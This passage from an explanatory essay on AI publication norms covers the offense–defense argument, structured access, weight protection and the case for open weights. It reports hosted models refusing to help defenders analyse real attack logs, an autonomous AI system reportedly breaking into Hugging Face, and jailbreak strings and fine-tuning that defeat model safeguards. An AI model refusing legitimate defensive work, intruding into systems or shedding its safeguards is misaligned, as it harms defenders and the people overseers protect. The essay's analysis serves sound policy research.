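The laboratory's best choice seems to be a demonstration with advice on how to respond. Publishing the app looks harmful because it brings in nearly all of the fraudsters and does little for the accountants. The paper and the weights are harder to judge because it depends on how good the resulting detectors would be and whether anybody could use them. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to compare forms of release instead of asking only whether to publish. They suggest, for example, that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release those first, or share some material only with other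 scientists.

The call-back rule also shows that social vulnerabilities aren't always hard to repair. Some frauds depend more on an institution's procedures than on deep human habits, and institutions change their procedures all the time. The example is better evidence that repairs spread slowly than that no easy repair exists.

### What the paper concludes and what it leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary. They "tentatively argue" that the security value of publishing AI research will be "net negative in a significant fraction of cases", and that this is truer of AI than of computer security. They don't say how large the fraction is.

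The argument has two conclusions. The first is that publishing does less for security in AI than in computer security. The difficulty of repair supports this quite well, provided that AI misuse exploits social arrangements more often than software attacks do. The second is that publishing AI research fairly often makes security worse on balance. This needs more evidence, because publication can bring smaller benefits in AI than in software and still do more good than harm. The analysis ends with only the first conclusion, that "at the least" the security value of publishing appears lower in AI.

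Neither conclusion is enough to decide whether to publish, because the paper considers only security. It leaves out the benefits of scientific openness for economic growth, quality of life, further research, international cooperation and civilian control of science. These could outweigh a loss of security, so the authors describe their analysis as one input to a decision about publication norms. They also note that openness lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account. The analysis also leaves out structural risks, which could count against publishing. These are harms, such as military instability or unemployment, that a technology's spread can cause without anyone misusing it.

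They discuss careless use in an appendix. A laboratory with poor safety standards might cause an outbreak, and the graduate student behind the Morris worm, an early program that spread between computers, hadn't meant it to be so destructive. Roughly the same conditions apply, with negligent users in place of attackers. But here the fault may lie in the technology, so researchers can sometimes fix it before they publish. If a text generator tends to produce racist sentences, they could delay its release until it no longer does.

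Later writers have sometimes stated the conclusion more strongly than the Oxford paper did. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* goes through the 2020 conditions one by one and attributes to the paper the view that open publication will likely favour offence as models grow more capable. The Oxford paper does not make that prediction. The later report's reasons also include faults in the models themselves, such as learned bias and the difficulty of telling a malicious instruction from a normal one. These faults are hard to repair, but Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with weaknesses in society that even a perfectly working model could be used to exploit. The later report does call the conclusion tentative and says that the balance will vary with the model, its use and the parts released.

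### Missing measurements and the breadth of "AI"

The paper contains no measurements. Shevlane and Dafoe support the premise that AI misuse mostly exploits social systems with plausible examples, and they qualify it with the words "as they seem to". They give no method for adding up the conditions, so two people could agree on every one of them and still disagree about the total. They acknowledge that others need to work out how to measure and weigh the conditions. Shevlane did not do this in his thesis, where he studies how people tried to govern AI research and does not try to substantiate the risks.

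*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of release decisions, still leaves open the rates that matter for attackers and defenders. It recommends that reviewers list the affected groups and each group's alternative sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists many open questions about how to steer the offense–defense balance towards safety, though it cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. That finding concerns biosecurity as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether a particular publication would make matters worse.

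A list without weights might also become a formality. A reader of the commentary *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* worried that risk frameworks encourage people to tick boxes and pass on responsibility instead of thinking about a new threat. The commentator replied that this framework is more a way to organise one's thoughts, and that even ticking boxes could be better than hardly thinking about large risks at all. That seems reasonable for researchers who would otherwise ignore misuse, but it is less reassuring if a company can fill in the list to suit a decision it has already made.

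The commentator otherwise admired the paper but noticed that it never discusses AI as a global catastrophic or existential risk. He or she guessed that the authors had kept to familiar dangers so that a wider audience would take them seriously. The paper's examples of AI misuse are mostly fake voices, fake text and the like, even though its comparison with other fields includes viruses and atomic bombs.

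"AI" also covers very different things, which complicates the argument. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a lie detector, a robotic soldier and a program that poses as a human on a dating app may have quite different offense–defense balances. AI that finds software flaws is a particularly important exception to their main claim. It exposes weaknesses in code, which programmers can often patch, so by the paper's own reasoning publishing such research might help defenders about as much as publishing the flaws does. It would also help attackers find flaws in systems that nobody is maintaining.

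In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Corsi, Kilian and Mallah argue that a single system can favour attackers in one area and defenders in another, and they describe the overall balance as unclear and contentious. They still think attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Their view agrees with the Oxford argument but doesn't independently confirm it, since they cite Shevlane's later work for part of their reasoning and measure nothing themselves.

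If the balance differs between areas, somebody has to combine the results. An essay called *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* shows how awkward this is. In an invented example, a country faces one conflict in which attack costs three times as much as defence, and another in which defence costs fifty times as much as attack. Taking the geometric mean gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{1} \times \frac{1}{50}} \approx \frac{1}{4},$$

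which favours attackers overall. But one could also weight each conflict by the harm it might do, or look only at the worst, and the essay leaves the choice open. Anyone who calls a publication "net negative" has to make a similar choice about fraudsters, governments and all the people they might attack.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises a different objection. It doubts the usefulness of asking whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and recommends asking how AI will shift it. This doesn't undermine the Oxford argument, which was always about how a publication changes the balance.

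### Should researchers count what others will publish?

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that their work adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore both arguments and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The reason is a collective action problem. Suppose ten laboratories can each build a harmful tool, and each expects at least one of the others to publish it. Each concludes that its own publication will make no difference, so all ten publish, even though each might have preferred that none did. The same thing can happen when a hundred papers each add one per cent to a dangerous ability, because none of them looks important on its own.

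For similar reasons, they recommend judging a line of research instead of a single paper. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda, but within months Grover and CTRL let users specify the kind of text they wanted. Research on generating images later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

But one laboratory cannot decide for the whole field. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent model next month, attackers will have it then whatever the first laboratory does. The rule also lets researchers take into account that attackers will discover the method in secret, but not that a colleague will publish it, even though attackers end up with the same knowledge either way.

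In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley described a dinner in March 2019 at which AI researchers played the review board of an imaginary company and decided whether to release inventions such as a video generator or a program that finds software flaws. Since withholding might delay similar work by only a few months or years, they suggested the more practical question of what defenders could do in that time. They also anticipated the Oxford argument by noting that few software bugs are as widespread and structural as the problem of synthetic video. In an informal survey of 20 researchers, some preferred openness in nearly all cases, some wanted review before publication, and others wanted to share only within trusted groups. But the researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication, the rules should be the same for everyone.

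Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), to which Shevlane contributed feedback, advises researchers to concentrate on the extra capability their own paper adds. This conflicts with the Oxford rule less than it first appears to, because the advice is about what to write when discussing a paper's consequences and is meant to spare readers the same general warnings in every paper. It acknowledges in a note that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and recommends a separate review for such cases. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) departs further from the rule, since it starts from the risk that a release adds to what already exists. It does allow comparisons with other, hypothetical situations, which could include a field in which everyone holds back.

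The rule works best as advice to groups setting a shared norm, such as conference organisers or companies that expect to keep an agreement. It is less convincing as a forecast of what one release will do. Shevlane argues in his thesis that staged release depends on coordination within the AI community. OpenAI got some coordination in 2019, when several companies held back their own models, but the students at Brown and the team at Salesforce published anyway. A laboratory that follows the rule alone gives up the benefits of publishing and may gain only a few weeks' delay.

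## Structured access, or lending the use of a model without handing it over

A laboratory that keeps its model secret also keeps it from everyone who would have used it well. In *Structured Access to AI Capabilities*, a 2022 chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*, Shevlane proposed a way to avoid much of this loss. He wrote that the debate about publication had concentrated on which information a developer should release, such as code or weights. Software is information that people can copy and pass on, but it is also a tool they can use without owning. For example, a bank's customers use its payment software every day, though few have seen its code.

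Under structured access, an AI developer lets people use or study a model through a controlled interaction but keeps the model itself. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered through an API. He wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading while still letting people use the safe ones.

He thinks withholding selected information can't achieve this, because no choice of what to withhold would allow only the good uses. Leaving out code or weights excludes people who lack the skill or money to recreate them, but a government propaganda office has plenty of both.

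### DialoGPT and the missing decoder

Shevlane's example of selective withholding is DialoGPT, a conversational model that Microsoft released in November 2019, the same month as the full GPT-2. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019, *DialoGPT*) trained models of GPT-2's design on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They removed exchanges that contained words on a blocklist and left out many forums likely to be offensive, but the model still occasionally produced toxic replies.

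Such a model needs a decoder to write anything, a separate program that picks each word from the probabilities the model calculates. Microsoft published the training code and the weights for three sizes of the model, but held back the decoder because of the toxic replies.

Outsiders soon supplied the missing decoder. Microsoft began listing their decoders on its code page in January 2020, and by March anyone could run the model through Hugging Face with a few lines of code. Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), the project's official page, directs readers to a ten-line decoder from Hugging Face. Before these decoders were available, the omission inconvenienced trolls and also researchers who wanted to study the model's biased and offensive replies, although Microsoft had given such study as a major reason for releasing the model.

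Microsoft also ran an invitation-only live demonstration with controls on toxic output. This was structured access on a small scale, since the company could choose who used the model and filter its replies. But the weights were already public, so people without an invitation could download them and run the model with someone else's decoder.

### The copy problem and structured transparency

Microsoft could not have taken back released weights, because a developer can't recall information that other people have copied. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *copy problem*. Whoever shares information loses technical control over how the recipient uses it, and can rely only on legal or social penalties afterwards. Dafoe and Garfinkel were among the paper's co-authors, and Shevlane's term "structured access" echoes its "structured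 transparency".

*Structured transparency*, a name that the engineer Eric Drexler suggested, means arranging a flow of information to meet standards set in advance for who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. Bomb-sniffing dogs are a simple example, since they let security staff find out whether a bag is safe without finding out what else is in it.

Trask and colleagues were mostly interested in personal data. A hospital that gives researchers its patient records so they can calculate the average weight of newborns also gives them everything else in the records. It could instead run the calculation itself and send them the average. Structured access is nearly the same arrangement, with a model's weights in place of the patient records.

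The comparison also covers what they call the *bundling problem*. A driver's licence shown to a doorman to prove age also reveals the owner's address. Similarly, a model that can draft a polite business letter can usually draft a fraudulent one, and a developer who hands over the weights can't provide one ability without the other.

A company that checks requests for signs of misuse can read what its customers write. Structured access therefore protects the model partly by reducing its users' privacy, which is one reason some customers want a copy they can run themselves. The company also learns more than anybody else from overseeing these requests and could misuse what it learns, so somebody has to oversee the company.

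### Use controls, and the controls that protect them

Shevlane distinguishes *use controls* from *modification and reproduction controls*. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what, and with which of its capabilities. Some are part of the software, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, and others are procedures, such as reviewing an applicant's plans. OpenAI, for example, required companies to get its approval before building GPT-3 into a product, and its rules forbade targeted political advertising. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or rebuilding it to escape the use controls.

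The university laboratory could offer its voice-copying program through a website. The software might copy a voice only after the speaker has recorded a sentence giving consent, and staff might accept only registered companies as customers. If the laboratory also lets customers download the program, a fraudster can delete the consent check and give the altered program to friends who never registered, so the use controls restrain only people who choose to follow them.

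The opposite mistake is to protect the program perfectly from copying and alteration but put no limits on its use. A fraudster can then use the laboratory's own website to produce the fake voice.

Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent every kind of copying. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a technique called *distillation*. A developer therefore also has to consider how many answers each user receives and how detailed they are.

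### Local copies and cloud services

The controls can apply to a program on the user's own computer (local deployment) or to a service on computers the developer runs or rents (cloud deployment). Shevlane thought structured access worked best in the cloud.

| Type of control | Local copy | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Use controls in the software | Limits built in before release | Filters that the developer can revise at any time |
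| Use controls in procedures | Licence terms, and perhaps vetting before the download | Vetting, monitoring of requests, and closing accounts |
| Modification and reproduction controls | Encryption, secure hardware, or weights that stop working if altered | Weights that users never receive, and limits on what they can extract through requests |

Procedural controls, such as licence terms, are particularly weak when users have their own copies of a model. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the case showed that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public.

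A developer can encrypt a model's weights so that a stolen file is useless without the key, though the computer still has to decrypt them to run the model. The developer can also require special hardware that hides the weights from the computer's owner.

A stranger approach is to make the weights fragile. People can usually change a neural network's weights slightly without affecting its answers much, so a thief can alter a stolen network and claim it as new. *MimosaNet* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) converts a trained network into one that gives the same answers but is extremely sensitive to any change in its weights. The paper does this for fully connected networks, a simple design. The method protects only against alteration, so someone who has the network can still copy it and run it unchanged.

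Shevlane listed protections of this kind, including encryption and MimosaNet, but thought developers would find it hard to rely on them. An attacker has a copy of the whole program and can work on it for months without the developer noticing. One person who succeeds can share the unlocked version with everyone, and the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

### Later attempts to protect released weights

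Researchers have returned to local copies since 2022 because cloud services also have drawbacks. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that customers must send private data to the provider and depend on the service being available. It reviews methods for *secure weight release*, which let people run a model locally without seeing its original weights.

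One such method is TaylorMLP, from *Taylor Unswift* (2024). It uses a Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a complicated function near a chosen point by a sum of simpler terms. In place of the original weights in some of the model's layers, the developer publishes the coefficients of the series. If $z$ is a layer's intermediate input and $z_0$ the chosen point, each of the layer's outputs becomes

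$$y \approx \sum_{n=0}^{N} \langle \Theta_n, (z-z_0)^n \rangle,$$

where the $\Theta_n$ are the published coefficients, the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and a larger $N$ gives a closer approximation.

The approximation barely affected accuracy. Across four tests, the language model Mistral-7B averaged 46.1% in its original form and 46.0% in the protected form. Fine-tuning the protected form lowered the average to 7.8%, so users apparently couldn't adapt the model to their own purposes. The protected form also produces text up to about eight times more slowly, which the method's developers hoped would discourage large-scale unauthorised use.

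But good test scores don't tell a developer whether a determined attacker can undo the protection. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote definitions of security like those in cryptography. In the most basic one, an attacker receives the released version and tries to reconstruct the original weights $W$. If the attempt is $W^*$, the method is secure when

$$\Pr[W^* \approx W] \le \varepsilon$$

for every attacker with realistic computing power, where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. They consider this too weak for practical use, because an attacker may do plenty of harm without recovering the exact weights. A stricter definition also requires that nobody can get the same answers from the released version more cheaply than its developer intended.

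Yang and colleagues found that TaylorMLP fails even the basic definition, because it does not keep the weights secret. They also proved that any method that fails this definition fails the stricter ones. They recommend that future methods come with formal proofs, and that researchers attack the methods before anyone relies on them. They also point out that a developer who has released a model in a broken format can't easily move it to a better one. The copy problem applies to protected weights too, so it is risky to trust any new protection with a dangerous model.

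Encryption has a similar limit. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format for model weights. Authorised users can decrypt the weights and run the model with ordinary software, but the file is useless to anyone who obtains it without permission. This seems useful against theft in transit to a customer, but much less useful against a customer who later breaks the rules. Cryptographic methods can also run a model without revealing the weights or the user's data, but Yang and colleagues report that this is orders of magnitude slower and more expensive than running it normally.

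Hardware has made more progress. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's Hopper chips it slows most requests to a language model by less than 7%, and hardly slows larger models at all. Google already sells businesses something like this. According to its *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, customers can run Gemini models on their own premises, inside sealed-off virtual machines and only on Google-certified hardware. The data stays on the customer's network, and Google advertises protection for the weights and the customer's prompts while the model is running.

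The seal isn't perfect. *From Models to Services* lists known attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour, and according to *CloakLM* (2026), somebody with physical access can read the weights from a chip's memory even when the sealing is switched on. This also matters for cloud services, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic often run their models in other firms' data centres. Who can open up the computer therefore matters more than where it is. Under Google's arrangement, the machine is in the customer's building, but Google keeps much of the control that Shevlane associated with the cloud.

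Most of these methods are meant to protect a company's property. They would make use controls harder to remove, but they don't provide any. Without a filter or monitoring, a customer could still ask the model for help with a fraud, even if the weights were perfectly sealed.

Other researchers accept that anyone may download and alter the weights, and try to make safeguards that survive such changes, so far with little success. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some models resist thousands of steps of further training, but that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Some researchers hoped that keeping dangerous material out of the training data would leave nothing for an attacker to bring back. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a model trained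 without such filtering could be given the same apparent resistance with little compute, by expressing the same model through a different arrangement of weights. The resistance may therefore have had little to do with what the model knew.

These defences are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to solve this with a common set of tests. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), readily available safeguards typically failed, as of November 2026, against the full range of alterations a user can make. This evidence supports Shevlane's preference for the cloud, with secure hardware as the most promising exception.

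### The Collingridge dilemma

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary of the chapter, Shevlane also defends structured access as a way to deal with the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, people can still control a new technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

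Publishing a model's weights means losing control of it on the first day, when the developer knows least about what people will do with it. With structured access, a developer that discovers serious harm can withdraw the model or restrict its uses. Meanwhile, outsiders can look for problems. Shevlane mentions researchers who used the GPT-3 API to test how truthful the model's answers were and to study its biases. He hoped such research could improve people's understanding of a model before it had spread irreversibly.

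Structured access is a good answer to the part of Collingridge's dilemma about losing control, but being technically able to withdraw a model doesn't make it easy to do so. If thousands of businesses have built products on the model, the company that withdraws it will lose revenue and its customers will protest. Collingridge had this kind of entrenchment in mind too. Genus and Stirling list his remedies as managing entrenchment, keeping options open, and choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct.

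His advice on keeping options open raises a problem for cloud services. He thought a system of many small units left society more choices than one that depends on a few very large units with specialised, expensive infrastructure. A few companies running enormous models in large data centres looks a lot like the arrangement he warned about. Structured access makes it easier to correct a mistake with one model, but it could make society more dependent on the companies that provide the models.

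### Deeper access for researchers, and a shared host

Shevlane thought that structured access in 2022 was immature, partly because a simple exchange of requests and answers is too limited for much research. *Interpretability* researchers, for instance, study what happens inside a model and normally need its weights. He suggested they could work remotely by sending their code to the company, which would run it on the model and return the results, much as the hospital did with the newborns' birth weights. OpenMined, to which several of the structured transparency authors belonged, was already building software for this.

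Somebody who sees a model's internal workings in enough detail might be able to reconstruct it. Shevlane treated the amount a company can safely reveal as an open research question. He also proposed special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial customers get. Outsiders would also have access to *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model from earlier in its training, so that they could study how its abilities developed.

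Structured access can also be extended to fine-tuning through the API, which OpenAI already allowed with GPT-3. This makes the distinction between using a model and modifying it less clear, because a customer could submit examples that train the model to ignore its safeguards. The company therefore has to control the training examples customers submit as well as their prompts.

Later work turned these suggestions into more specific requirements. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated what access outside researchers need. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time evaluators have for testing. Time is easy to overlook, but full access to a model for two days may be less useful to an evaluator than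 ordinary API access for two months.

Shevlane was also concerned about who sets the rules. OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and he suggested that companies could leave these decisions to a trusted, neutral third party. Governments might eventually prohibit some uses and require companies to let outsiders study widely used models. He also proposed a shared body that would host models for several developers.

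Such a body would have suited the team behind Grover, which had to vet applicants itself. A university group like that could deposit its model with the host and leave vetting and monitoring to the host's staff, who would gain experience with each case. But a host holding many developers' models would be an attractive target for thieves, and large companies might refuse to entrust it with their most valuable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a related proposal, that regulators administer different levels of access for learning, exploration and advanced work. This would take decisions about access away from developers, but it depends on regulators having the expertise to make them.

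### What has to be true for structured access to work

Structured access requires, above all, that nobody can freely download an equivalent model. If one is available, anyone who wants to avoid the controls can use it, and the controls mostly inconvenience people with no bad intentions. DialoGPT's invitation-only demonstration had this weakness from the start, because Microsoft itself offered an equivalent model for download. More often the equivalent comes from a competitor. In February 2026, *TamperBench* put the most capable open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

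A gap of several months means that controls on any particular ability may matter only briefly, unless the developers of open-weight models also hold that ability back. Structured access therefore shares the collective action problem that Shevlane and Dafoe had described for publication, but it risks less than secrecy does. A laboratory that withholds its model entirely and then sees a rival publish an equivalent has deprived everyone of the benefits for nothing. If it had offered the model through an API, people could at least have used it in the meantime.

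The developer must also be able to tell harmful uses from harmless ones with reasonable effort, which is easier for some capabilities than for others. A request to imitate a named politician's voice is suspicious in itself, but a request for a persuasive letter might come from a charity or from a fraudster posing as one.

Developers who adopt structured access still have to decide how much of their research to publish. A company can keep its weights on its own computers but publish a paper detailed enough for a well-funded rival to build the same model and give it away.

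## The case for open weights

Structured access is worth its drawbacks only if releasing a model's weights would add noticeably to the harm people can already do. In February 2024, 25 researchers led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued that nobody had yet shown this for most kinds of misuse. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describes what someone would have to establish before calling open-weight models dangerous, but doesn't claim that they are harmless.

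### Marginal risk in six steps

The *marginal risk* of a release is the harm it adds beyond the harm people can already do with closed models, web searches and older software. A chatbot that gives accurate facts about a deadly virus adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts.

To assess marginal risk they adapted threat modelling from computer security into six steps. One of their examples is the automated search for software flaws. Could an open-weight model help an intruder find a way into a company's network? It plainly could, and an assessment that stopped there would count against release. The six steps go further:

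1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is anyone from a lone hacker to a government, looking for flaws in other people's software.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. Attackers already have an edge, since they need only one flaw and defenders have to deal with all of them. They have also long had free search tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program vast numbers of odd inputs until it fails.
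3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and arrange their protections in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded in using one this way. A hosted model might not be much safer, because its provider would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security team's.
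5. Work out how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. Language models had already extended the reach of a popular fuzzer, and defenders can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can.
6. State the assumptions. The main ones are that defenders will keep their access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that better models won't greatly change the balance.

They judged this marginal risk to be low. Following the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open-weight image generators let people with no skill produce them, and users can fine-tune a generator to depict a particular person. The harm was already well documented. Many of these models run on a phone, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Websites can remove the images and the fine-tuned models, but people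 also share them through anonymous or encrypted channels.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't by itself show that open weights make society less safe.

Such assessments can go out of date quickly. The low rating for flaw-finding depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't upset the balance between offense and defense. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the paper, have since become less confident of that. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they wrote that AI might upset the balance in cybersecurity, as early computer worms once did. They considered schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

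An analyst whose only baseline for each model is its predecessor can miss harm that accumulates over many small steps. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule for the whole field was meant to prevent this. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, objects to waiting for evidence of harm. It concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but doesn't take this as evidence of safety, because developers may learn that a model was too dangerous only after they have published it. That is a good reason to test for marginal risk before release, but it doesn't remove the need to show that the risk exists.

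### What people gain from having the weights

Anyone who has the weights can examine a model without its developer's permission. Companies regularly retire hosted models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them. Safety filters also hinder some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including abusive behavior. But weights alone don't make a model transparent. For example, researchers also need the training data to check whether it included the questions in a test.

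Outside scrutiny can also help attackers. In 2023 researchers used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that made the models comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues treat this as a danger of open weights, but the companies presumably wanted to know about the weakness.

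Seger's group, which included Ben Garfinkel, accepted that open-sourcing most software and AI had so far done much more good than harm. They worried about the most capable models of the near future, and argued that developers could provide many of the benefits of open-sourcing them in less risky ways. For scrutiny, they proposed research APIs, downloads for vetted laboratories, outside auditors, and rewards for members of the public who report failures. OpenAI tried such rewards with ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions for \$20,000 in prizes, though the submissions seemed to reveal little that its own testers had missed. Seger's group also recognised that a company could choose friendly auditors and favour researchers who serve its interests. How well these alternatives work therefore depends on how access is decided.

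Privacy is harder to provide through structured access. A hospital or bank can run a downloaded model on its own computers and adapt it with its own records, without sending those records to anyone. Google's sealed copies of Gemini offer some of this privacy, but customers can't freely alter them.

Open weights also let small companies build products without paying for the training. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours on specialised chips, which would have cost about \$6 million to rent in early 2024. By Microsoft's count, more than 270 companies and organisations have signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of such models. Many of the signers, including Nvidia and Microsoft, sell the chips or cloud services on which people run them. Kapoor and colleagues, however, doubt that open weights will weaken a few firms' hold on the chip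 market. Seger and colleagues add that a company that publishes a model can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and recruit people who already know its tools. Open weights probably do more to increase the number of companies applying AI than the number deciding how the leading models develop.

Local control matters most when a provider withdraws its service or refuses a request. In June 2026 a US government order restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, the company switched both off worldwide because it couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. If the models had been available to download, nobody could have switched off the copies people already had.

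A month later, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face's computers through a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It did in hours what would usually take days, and the login credentials in the records never left the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's, and that OpenAI models, including one not yet released, had carried out the intrusion. Closed models had thus carried out the attack, while safeguards on other closed models hindered the defence.

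The Hugging Face incident is the best single piece of evidence that defenders need open weights, but it is only one incident, at a company whose business is hosting open models. Hugging Face said it wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could give vetted security teams a less restricted version, which is the sort of use control that Shevlane had in mind. However, it would have to vet them before the attack, and the victim would still have to send its credentials to another company. A security specialist described a similar problem to SC Media, saying he had kept using an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly refused to examine attack code.

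### Resilience and the time before a capability spreads

Some writers think the choice between open and closed weights matters less than people suppose, because dangerous capabilities will spread either way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on how many people can obtain powerful AI. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and governments can easily afford even the most expensive training. As training gets cheaper, a state trying to stop the spread would have to monitor more and more people.

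They also think that relying on nonproliferation leaves society unprepared if it fails. One theft of weights could undo it, and a flaw in a model that thousands of products share would expose all of them at once, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. They would rather invest in *resilience*, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a terrorist who gets advice from a chatbot still needs materials and equipment. Restricting access to these works no matter where the advice came from.

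Narayanan and Kapoor count open releases among the measures that increase resilience. They say that other such measures, like early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. Open releases would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Their case for open weights thus depends partly on the forecast that AI will develop like earlier technologies, which many researchers reject.

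Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, takes the danger of catastrophic misuse more seriously but reaches a similar conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes the most advanced models at any given time from models with a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because those models need enormous computing clusters. A model with a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year, and within a couple of years it may run on a good laptop. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

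Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. One can write its length as

$$B = t_{\text{spread}} - t_{\text{warning}},$$

where $t_{\text{warning}}$ is when people can clearly foresee the ability and $t_{\text{spread}}$ is when it becomes widely available. Suppose the buffer is 12 months and hospitals need 18 months to secure their computers. They will be six months late, unless developers hold the ability back for six months longer or somebody foresees it six months earlier. Toner supports both. In the meantime she would have governments help the operators of power grids and water systems prepare, get new abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

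The outcome then depends on whether the buffer gives defenders enough time to finish their work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that restrictions could gain a few months at most. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that a capable model could soon help people turn viruses into weapons, while the defence would take years even if all went well. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, and that her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. Nonproliferation will probably fail, but that doesn't make adaptation likely to succeed. It does mean that a developer who withholds weights achieves little unless somebody uses the time to prepare defences.

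### Opening models by degrees

*Beyond the Binary* recommends making a model more open as its developer shows that this is safe. Most existing models could stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, its developer could let only verified researchers download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or let them work with it in a closed-off computing environment. Seger and colleagues similarly advise against open-sourcing some models "at least initially", and expect some to become safe to publish as society's defences improve.

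Restricted downloads are the weak point of this plan. In 2023 Meta gave only approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked onto the public internet within about a week. Medical records can leak too, but a leaked model is useful to far more people. The closed-off environment, a form of structured access, seems safer.

A graded system also needs developers to use the same grades. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and did not release the weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of an updated model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for comparing their risks.

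### Common ground with the Oxford paper

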